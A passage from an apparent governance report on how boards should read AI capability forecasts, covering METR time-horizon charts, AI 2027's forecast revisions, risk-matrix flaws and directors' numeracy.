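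The disagreement that matters to a board is over whether AI's ability to do real work is growing as fast as the chart shows. If real work lags the tests by a constant factor of 33, it is about five doublings behind, but the chart still shows the right pace. If the gap is widening, the chart exaggerates the pace too, and lead times based on it will be too short. Four months of data from one company can't show which is happening. But a frontier developer can log its own staff's tasks, and its directors can ask to see the result next to METR's line.

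### What a logarithmic axis does to readers

Each centimetre on a linear axis represents the same number of hours, while each centimetre on a logarithmic axis represents the same multiple, so the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 32 to 64. Steady doubling therefore appears as an ever-steeper curve on a linear axis and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

The public saw both linear and logarithmic charts during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) tested how people read them in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed Americans the same count of deaths on one scale or the other. When asked a basic question about which week had seen more deaths, 84% of those with the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. People with the logarithmic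 chart also made less accurate predictions.

Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, likewise found that readers made worse predictions from the logarithmic chart. Readers of that chart also thought the disease was less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. A short explanation of the scale reduced these effects but did not remove them. Ryan and Evers recommend showing the public linear charts. If a presenter has to use a logarithmic chart, they recommend putting a linear one next to it.

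The effect on decisions is less certain than the effect on understanding. Sevi and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in Canada and found that the choice of scale did not change people's support for confinement. All three studies tested members of the public with charts of deaths or cases. A director with a career in finance may have seen many logarithmic charts, but task length is a less familiar measure than deaths, which could make either scale harder to interpret.

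The table describes one imaginary series plotted on two charts, each 12 centimetres tall with a vertical axis that ends at 64 hours. The linear axis starts at zero, and the logarithmic axis starts at one hour.

| Date | Time horizon | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1 hour | 0.2 cm | 0 cm |
| May 2025 | 2 hours | 0.4 cm | 2 cm |
| September 2025 | 4 hours | 0.8 cm | 4 cm |
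| January 2026 | 8 hours | 1.5 cm | 6 cm |
| May 2026 | 16 hours | 3 cm | 8 cm |
| September 2026 | 32 hours | 6 cm | 10 cm |
| January 2027 | 64 hours | 12 cm | 12 cm |

On the linear chart, progress seems almost flat in 2025 and then takes off in 2026. This apparent take-off comes from the chart's scale, because the time horizon doubles every four months throughout. If the presenter had drawn the chart in January 2026 with 8 hours at the top, the sudden rise would have appeared in 2025. On the logarithmic chart, the line is straight even though the first four-month step adds one hour and the last adds 32. A director could take the straight line to mean that models gain the same number of hours at each step.

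The scale also changes how uncertainty looks. On the logarithmic chart, an interval from half the estimate to double it always extends 2 centimetres up and 2 down, which looks modest. On the linear chart, the same interval around the last point runs from 6 centimetres to 24, far off the top of the page. A logarithmic chart is better for checking whether the pace has changed, while a linear one better shows how many hours are in doubt.

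Neither scale measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold jumps and cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has equal steps like those on a thermometer. METR acknowledges in its March study that human time is a very imperfect stand-in for difficulty. A straight line on the logarithmic chart therefore shows that horizons have doubled steadily, but not that models have improved by equal amounts.

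### A caption for directors

A caption has to give the success rate, the kind of task, the interval and the scale, because a reader can't work out any of them from the point. It should also give the 80% horizon and say which task set METR used, since results from the older set and the November one may not be comparable. For a logarithmic chart that ends with Claude Opus 4.6, it might read:

> In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled newcomer 12 hours. The true figure could easily be 5 hours or 60. The model had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes about an hour. METR used its older task set, which contains few 12-hour tasks and none that depend mainly on judgement. Each gridline marks a task length double that of the one below it. The chart does not show how close any model is to our safety thresholds.

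Without the last sentence, a director may look for a danger level on the vertical axis. No number of hours marks the point at which a model can help build a weapon or automate research. A company that draws its own threshold on METR's chart has to explain why it chose that task length and state which success rate it used.

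## AI 2027 and the record of AI forecasts

In April 2025 a research group called the AI Futures Project extended METR's time-horizon trend and wrote a story about where it might lead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose models take over coding and then AI research during 2027. The team counted almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks. The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later, but many visitors probably took it for the central forecast.

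### What the year in the title stood for

The first big milestone in the story is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story it arrives in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement published with the story, gave these dates for it:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
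| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

A later milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median AGI forecasts held in April 2025, which were 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's opening page saying that, when they published it, 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

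Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the project began but moved to 2028 during the writing. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, and would have been annoying to change. A board paper that takes months to prepare can go out of date in the same way, since most of its other pages depend on the headline date.

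### How the likeliest year can be probably wrong

An imaginary forecast shows how the mode can come years before the median:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

This forecaster's mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, but they give the milestone only a 20% chance of arriving that year. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the milestone can't arrive much before 2027 but could arrive decades after it.

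The mode can also stay the same when the forecast changes. Suppose new evidence makes long delays less plausible, and the forecaster moves 10 percentage points from the last row to 2028, 2029 and 2030. The median moves earlier, to 2029, but the mode stays at 2027, so a board that received only the mode would not learn of the change.

### The case for and against a dated story

Each detail in a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team chose what it thought most likely for the large questions, then had to add specifics it knew were each unlikely. He put the chance of the AIs developing the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. If the story's year also has a 20% chance of being right, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 2–4%.

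Readers often find a story more believable when it is more detailed. AI 2027 also has a year in its title and chapter headings such as "Late 2025" that tie events to dates, while the intervals that run past 2050 are in a table in a supplement. Like the less numerate readers in the Oregon experiments, some readers may have relied more on the narrative than on the stated probabilities.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had good reasons for making AI 2027 so specific. They say that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. They wrote a full draft, threw it away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, recommended the scenario, saying that nobody has a crystal ball but that such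 writing can help people notice important questions.

The story has also been easy to check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its numbers with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was behind schedule. If the 65% pace continued, the events the story places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, with more data, the estimate had risen to about 75% of the predicted pace.

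A board could get most of these benefits from a scenario with no year in its title. Management could date events in months from a first milestone, such as the day models take over most coding, and give the probability of reaching that milestone by each of several dates. Directors would still have to ask which safeguards the company needs by month six.

### Later, then sooner

The team has changed its dates repeatedly since publication. These are its medians for AGI:

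| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner |

In November 2026 the authors gave a probability instead, a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028.

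Some of these changes came from revisions to the forecasting models rather than from news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than the original model had. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less of it from new evidence. A board that sees a date move by three years should ask how much of the change came from each.

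In April 2026, by contrast, the dates moved earlier, largely because of new evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. His median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

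Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of these forecasters, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

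Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. He points out that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. People who expect a bottleneck between those two milestones, such as a shortage of data from other fields, therefore have no reason to change their minds because of the report. His objection applies more to the 35–65% for AGI than to the forecast for AI research.

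### How the press reported the changes

The press reported the January 2026 revision as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". AI Futures Project replied that several publications had compared the mode of the old forecast with medians from the new one, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the team's website that was based on Lifland's assumptions. The team wrote to each publication, and the only one that answered denied making a mistake.

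Kokotajlo's median moved from about the middle of 2028 to December 2030, a delay of almost two and a half years. Comparing the earlier mode, the middle of 2027, with the new median made the delay look a year longer, at almost three and a half years. The team accepted some of the blame for this because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

In November the headlines described a change of mind in the other direction. The headline of Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), in Defense One, goes on to say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that a former OpenAI researcher, Kokotajlo, has changed his position. The article carefully gives METR's ranges and caveats, but the page's summary says the predicted date moved up by five months. That figure is the team's estimate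 of how far AI's contribution to progress has run ahead of the scenario, while Kokotajlo's own date moved by at least a year.

The team added to the confusion by writing in its own headline that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 "after all". That wording implies that 2027 was the original forecast, a reading the team had spent January correcting.

If directors remember only "2027" from a forecast, any new date sounds like a retraction, even when the forecaster has only lowered the chance of a 2027 arrival from 20% to 12%. Directors who approved a safeguard because of the old date may then feel misled. A revised board page should therefore give the old and new values of the same statistic for the same milestone, with a sentence on what caused the change.

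### The growth curve under the dates

Critics of the original timeline model objected most to its assumption about growth. Lifland assigned a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, models would reach any time horizon, however long, in less than 45 months.

The choice of curve affects the forecast more than most of the data does. The model starts from a 15-minute horizon at an 80% success rate, and Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a ten-year horizon. If a year's work is 2,000 hours, getting there takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months at a steady pace and 37 months on the accelerating curve. Raising the requirement tenfold, to 100 years, would add 15 months at the steady pace but only two on the accelerating curve. A director shown dates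 from the accelerating curve could mistake that small change for evidence that the forecast is robust.

Lifland and Jurkovic defended the curve partly by arguing that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. They also pointed to faster doubling in 2024, but admitted that this rested on few data points. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, which moved this method's median forecast from 2027 to 2029. The authors later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were writing that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", and they now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

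The team also found two clear errors. A bug in the code exaggerated how much early AI help would speed up research and moved one model's median by about nine months. A widely shared graph also showed a curve that the model had not produced. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the wrong curve and 1.04 times the pace of a corrected one, so the same results look slow or roughly on schedule depending on which curve a reader uses. Companies should archive the numbers behind a chart along with the chart itself.

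Lifland allowed for mistakes like these in his published median. His two models gave 2027 and 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 because the models might be flawed or incomplete. An adjusted forecast like his serves directors better than raw model output, as long as the page shows both.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked how forecasters had done since early 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Several of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

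| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
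| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that AI had found to one of these problems. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

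The timing of the scoring exaggerates the pattern a little. Four of the six forecasts in the table were for the end of 2026, and Todd scored them in October. If a quantity only rises, a forecast of it can prove too low before its deadline, but not too high. Todd's own median of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may yet turn out to be too high. Timing can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 32% and 94%, though.

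Other scored forecasts erred in both directions. In a survey of predictions for the end of 2025, cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and it scored 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and thought that having overshot gave forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later, so a panel's median depends partly on who is on the panel. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

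Todd attributes his misses largely to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra did much the same in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend held, with a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours. By November METR was reporting models that could complete tasks about a working week long, near the top of her range, although it used a new task set.

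A forecast halfway between two trends will be wrong whichever one continues. If many forecasters choose the midpoint and the faster trend continues, they will all underestimate progress. The six misses in Todd's table are therefore closer to a single surprise than to six independent ones.

### Correcting the centre and the width

Errors on one side call for moving the centre of an interval, while scattered errors call for widening it. Suppose a company has ten past lead-time forecasts and divides each actual lead time by the one it had forecast:

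0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3

A ratio below 1 means the capability came sooner than forecast. The median ratio is 0.75, and the middle eight values run from 0.6 to 1.0. If the team's new forecast is 12 months, its record suggests a central estimate of 9 months and an 80% interval of about 7 to 12 months. If the team instead kept 12 months as the centre and widened the interval equally on both sides to include month 7, the interval would be 7 to 17 months. Directors would still plan around month 12, and the record gives little reason to expect the capability to arrive in most of the added months.

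Applying such a correction mechanically would be risky. Todd says he had fixed his mistakes by the end of 2025, so shortening his later forecasts by the old ratio would correct them twice. The trend could also slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again during most of 2026. A company could show both the team's forecast and a version adjusted for past errors, and let the team argue for whichever it believes.

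The size of a miss also helps show whether a forecast's range was too narrow. A result outside Cotra's 60% interval would be unremarkable, because two in five should fall there. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues report that even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's work. They took that as a sign that their model was wrong and began looking for the reason. Their inferred 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI depends on METR's rough guess about AI's share, so the result would be less surprising if Tadepalli's lower share is right.

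Boards can see all this only if someone prints past forecasts beside the outcomes. Thresholds that are still years away have no outcomes yet, but the team can forecast test scores and revenue within the next year and score those forecasts. It can also print its earlier forecasts of when the threshold will be reached. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved by almost two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026, so a one-year interval around any of those dates would have been much too narrow.

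## Risk matrices and directors' numeracy

Boards oversee many risks besides dangerous AI, and companies often fit them all on one page with a risk matrix, or heat map, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each risk goes into one cell, and the cell's colour, usually green, yellow or red, shows how urgent it is. A company could easily add "a model crosses our biological threshold" to the grid it already uses for lawsuits and cyberattacks, and directors would then see the whole forecast as one coloured square.

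### How the grid sorts risks

This example covers losses of up to $1 billion:

| Chance | Under $250 million | $250–500 million | $500–750 million | $750 million–1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 50–75% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 25–50% | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–25% | Green | Green | Green | Green |

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating. For example, a matrix might put a 27% chance and a 49% chance of losing $600 million in the same yellow cell, although the expected losses are $162 million and $294 million. A $200 million safeguard that prevented the whole loss would be worth buying only at 49%. The same matrix might rate a 24% chance green and a 26% chance yellow, although their expected losses differ by only $12 million. Cox found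 that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A grid can also put risks in the wrong order. A 24% chance of losing $1 billion is green, while a 26% chance of losing $260 million is yellow, although the green risk has more than three times the expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the second leak, which loses less fuel in total, would get the higher overall rating because each spill is bigger.

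Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when more severe risks are less likely, as is common. Suppose a simpler grid has two rows and two columns, with probability divided at 50% and loss at $50 million. It rates a risk "low" if both values are in the lower half and "medium" if only one is. A 70% chance of losing $5 million and a 5% chance of losing $70 million are both "medium", with an expected loss of $3.5 million each. A 37% chance of losing $38 million is "low", with an expected loss of about $14 million. A board that used the grid to decide which of two risks was worse would always be wrong when comparing the "low" risk with either of the others, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

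His other two objections are that colours are a poor basis for dividing up a budget, and that people can give the same risk opposite ratings because the inputs are subjective. The second problem would be severe for a capability threshold. If a model could help a novice build a weapon, the harm might be nothing or catastrophic, so two careful people could put the risk in different severity columns.

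Better colouring only partly helps, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. A 25% chance of losing $800 million, a 50% chance of losing $400 million and an 80% chance of losing $250 million all have an expected loss of $200 million. All the combinations with that expected loss lie on a curve, which has to cut through some cells because their edges are straight. Cox therefore required only a few sensible properties, such as that every red risk should be worse than every green one and that a small change should not turn green straight into red. With three colours and four equal bands on each axis, only the colouring in the table has all these properties.

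The whole bottom row of that table is green, including a 24% chance of the worst loss on the grid. A frontier developer that followed Cox's rules with equal bands would colour its most catastrophic risks green unless they were more than 25% likely. Narrower bands for small probabilities reduce this problem. The likelihood bands in the UK government's National Risk Register start at "less than 0.2%" and rise about fivefold at each step. But if impact also rises fivefold from one column to the next, two risks in the same cell can differ almost 25-fold in expected loss.

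Some companies number the rows and columns and multiply the two, which looks more rigorous than it is. A risk with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1 scores 4, the same as a risk with 2 for both. If the company numbers its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the first risk scores 8 and the second still scores 4. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* also notes that the grid has no place to show uncertainty. A forecaster who puts the chance between 20% and 60% has to pick one of three rows.

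### A forecast without a date

The grid has no time axis, so it can't show lead time. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, accepts that they leave out timeframes. The row has to refer to some period, such as the next year, and the choice of period can decide the colour. With the eleven equally likely lead times from the earlier example, the chance of a crossing is 36% within six months, 64% within a year and 91% within two years. If a crossing would cost $600 million, the cell is yellow for six months and red for one or two years.

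Even if every probability in a risk matrix covers the same period, the matrix doesn't show when in that period a crossing is likely. Suppose two forecasts made on 1 January both give a 60% chance that AI will cross the same capability threshold within a year. In the first, any crossing that year would come before April, and in the second, after October. A safeguard that takes nine months to build, started on 1 January, would be too late in the first case and ready in the second, but both forecasts would go in the same cell. A company could print dates beside the grid, but directors would then get the useful information from the dates rather than the grid.

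### How well people read the grid

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the UK public. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing them, such as which of two risks had fallen more. The questions were hard because each level on the scale was five times the one below. A fall from level 4 to level 3 might take a risk from 20% to 4%, a cut of 16 percentage points. A fall from level 3 to level 1 might take it from 4% to 0.16%, which is less than 4 points but looks twice as large on the grid.

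In the first experiment, people given a standard grid got 7.6 questions right on average, and people given a short paragraph of text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. People given a grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better than those given the text. The second experiment also varied the labels on the scale (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625) and whether the explanation of each level appeared in a separate key or in the display itself.

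| Display | Correct out of 18, labels 1 to 5 | Correct out of 18, labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grid, separate key | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Standard grid, explained on the axes | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Grid with growing cells, separate key | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Grid with growing cells, explained on the axes | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Paragraph of text, separate key | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Paragraph of text, explained in the text | 7.1 | 9.2 |

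The labels made by far the biggest difference, raising the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. Part of this gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer almost directly from the new labels, but a clear advantage remained when those questions were excluded. With the better labels and a separate key, people scored about as well with a plain paragraph as with the grids. A board considering one or two risks therefore loses little by reading sentences instead of a grid.

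More people preferred the familiar labels (42%) than the new ones (35%), but those who had used the new ones for a few minutes were evenly divided. Sutherland and colleagues also warn that a label such as 625 could make a rough estimate look exact. A company can avoid this by labelling the rows with the probabilities themselves.

Colour may distort decisions too. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the same Cambridge research group, summarises later studies in which people favoured actions that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. On the grid above, cutting a $600 million risk from 26% to 24% turns it green, while cutting it from 49% to 27% leaves it yellow, although the second cut is eleven times as large. The most numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet advises against colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade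 them. *Color and Risk Evaluation* suggests that this advice matters most when the colour boundaries are arbitrary and the readers are numerate but untrained in using matrices, as many finance directors may be.

### The case for keeping it

People who use risk matrices mostly defend them as a way to start a conversation. The accountants' body AICPA & CIMA recommends heat maps for workshops, where managers can see how a risk in one part of the organisation affects another, and for reporting the results to boards. The risk consultant Læssøe calls the matrix a "first-stop discussion tool" for emerging risks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first.

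It is reasonable to defend risk matrices as a quick way to sort risks. A board can't spend half an hour on each of forty risks, and a rough sorting in ten minutes is better than discussing whichever one was in the news. The experiments by Sutherland and colleagues don't test this use, because they never showed more than two risks at once. Cox asks for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind the grid, while Krisper wants companies to stop using matrices.

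However, a risk matrix may screen out a catastrophic risk that has a 5% chance of happening. A company could keep the matrix and add a rule that every risk in the highest impact column gets its own page, whatever its colour. The board would then always see the dates and probabilities for a capability threshold in that column.

### Measuring numeracy

Replacing the coloured cells of a risk matrix with probabilities helps only directors who can use probabilities. The Berlin Numeracy Test, which the psychologist Edward Cokely and his colleagues published in 2012, measures this ability with a few questions. One describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. The choir has 100 men, and 300 of the 500 people outside it are men. Test-takers have to work out the chance that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

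The town has 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the chance that a man sings is 25%. Someone who answers 20% has divided 100 by the 500 singers, which gives the chance that a singer is a man. The arithmetic is simple, but people have to work out which group the question is about.

Older numeracy tests are easier than the Berlin test. In one question, people choose the largest risk from 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Researchers often combine the Berlin test with an easier one when they study the general public, because the Berlin test alone does not distinguish very well between people with low scores.

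### What less numerate people rely on

Ellen Peters's review *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* reports that less numerate people rely more on their emotions, their mood and their trust in experts. The studies of intelligence reports found that they also rely more on the story. A less numerate director's view of a forecast might therefore depend largely on whether they trust the chief executive.

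In one experiment, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jellybean from a bowl. One bowl had 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the other had 1 out of 10, which gives a better chance. A third of the less numerate people chose the 100-bean bowl, compared with 5% of the more numerate. A director could be more worried by "9 of our 100 tests failed" than by "1 in 10 failed".

Less numerate people also reacted more strongly to wording. They rated a student who got 74% of an exam right more highly than one who got 26% wrong, and more numerate people showed less of this effect. The difference remained after controlling for self-reported scores on a college entrance test, so general ability probably doesn't explain it. In another study, people read about the danger from a mental patient. The less numerate saw less risk when told that 10% of similar patients were expected to be violent than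 when told that 10 out of every 100 were, while the more numerate saw about the same risk either way.

High numeracy can also bias judgment. One group of people rated the attractiveness of a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 at 9.4 out of 20. A separate group rated the same bet with a 5-cent penalty for losing at 14.9, although the penalty made it a worse bet. In a later study, only the more numerate people showed this effect, apparently because comparing $9 with 5 cents made $9 feel like a lot. A board paper that prints a trivial cost next to a large benefit might appeal to a former finance chief for the same reason.

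### Formats that narrow the gap

Peters recommends giving every probability the same denominator. A board paper might put the chances of crossing three thresholds this year at 1 in 5, 1 in 20 and 3 in 50. These are easier to compare when written as 20, 5 and 6 in 100. When Peters wrote in 2008, researchers had not yet tested whether this helped less numerate readers in particular. Sutherland and colleagues used a common denominator in their second experiment because people often misjudge which of two "1 in X" risks is larger.

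Frequencies also help with questions like the one about the choir. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a safety test flags 9 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 safe ones. The test flags 27 models, 9 of which are dangerous, so a flagged model has a one in three chance of being dangerous. A director who is told only that the test catches 90% of dangerous models may conclude that the chance is 90%.

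Peters found mixed evidence on whether percentages or frequencies are easier to understand, and frequencies can frighten people. When experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When others read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% refused. A company should therefore choose one format and keep to it, so that a change in wording doesn't look like a change in risk.

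The evidence for leaving out less relevant information is better. In one study, people who saw only the most important facts about hospitals understood them better and chose better hospitals than people who also saw less relevant facts, such as the number of beds. Another study found that people did better when higher numbers meant higher quality. Peters reports that such changes help people with poor numeracy even more. In her pilot study with students, simple changes to a guide to breast cancer treatment removed the gap in understanding between more and less numerate readers.

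Numeracy might also matter less with a standard grid than with text. An exploratory analysis of the first flood experiment suggested this, but the second experiment did not confirm it.

### Numerate directors and directors who know AI

Directors are usually well educated, but that doesn't guarantee numeracy. Peters cites a highly educated sample in which 16% got simple questions wrong, such as whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the largest risk. In surveys for the Royal Statistical Society, about 40% of the British members of parliament questioned in 2011 correctly gave the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses as 25%, and about half of those questioned ten years later did. These results are a reason to expect numeracy to vary widely on a board, but neither group consisted of company directors, so the results can't show how many directors would struggle.

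Surveys of directors tend to ask about AI, which is a different kind of knowledge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* collects several:

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| EY, 2025 | Two-thirds of directors say their boards don't know enough about AI |
| National Association of Corporate Directors, 2025 | 27% of boards have formally added AI governance to committee charters |
| Protiviti and BoardProspects, 2026 | 26% discuss AI at every board meeting |
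| The Conference Board, 2026 | 23% of directors call themselves fluent in AI |

The people who wrote the post advise boards on AI, so they have an interest in finding a gap. The figures are also self-reported, and directors' descriptions of their own skills can differ greatly from what they can demonstrate. 23% call themselves fluent, more than eight times the 2.7% with disclosed AI expertise in the Conference Board's earlier count, although the two figures may not cover the same companies.

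A retired insurance executive may understand a 10th percentile but not what a model has to do to cross a threshold. That director needs a plain description of the capability and the test for it. A software founder may understand the capability but misread the percentile, and needs the probability in a form that is hard to misread. Recruiting an AI specialist to the board addresses only the gap in technical knowledge, so the board still needs probabilities presented clearly.

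### What managers leave out

Even a numerate board with AI expertise depends on what managers choose to send it. The blog post describes "clueless" boards that get a "sanitized two-page update once a quarter". For *The Influence of Cognitive Communication Factors* (2025), Ó Madagáin, Kirwan and O'Riordan interviewed 24 senior finance executives about how they write for boards.

Most said they report bad news openly, and many try to avoid surprising directors. But one compared the job to a game in which the writer gives directors just enough information that they "don't ask too many questions". Another spoke of postponing bad news and shielding it. Most saw themselves as a filter between the board and the people who produce the data.

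Honest writers can mislead directors as well. Ó Madagáin and colleagues found signs of the "curse of knowledge", experts' tendency to assume that others know what they know. One executive admitted never considering how directors might interpret a report, and said it was perhaps naive to assume that they understood financial statements. Another was "shocked" at how much directors understood. A researcher who works with time horizons every day could easily forget to tell a board that "eight hours" refers to a 50% success rate.

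One executive said that directors who don't understand a report are sometimes too embarrassed to say so and instead tell the writer it's fine. Another was tempted to include a deliberate mistake to find out whether anyone was reading.

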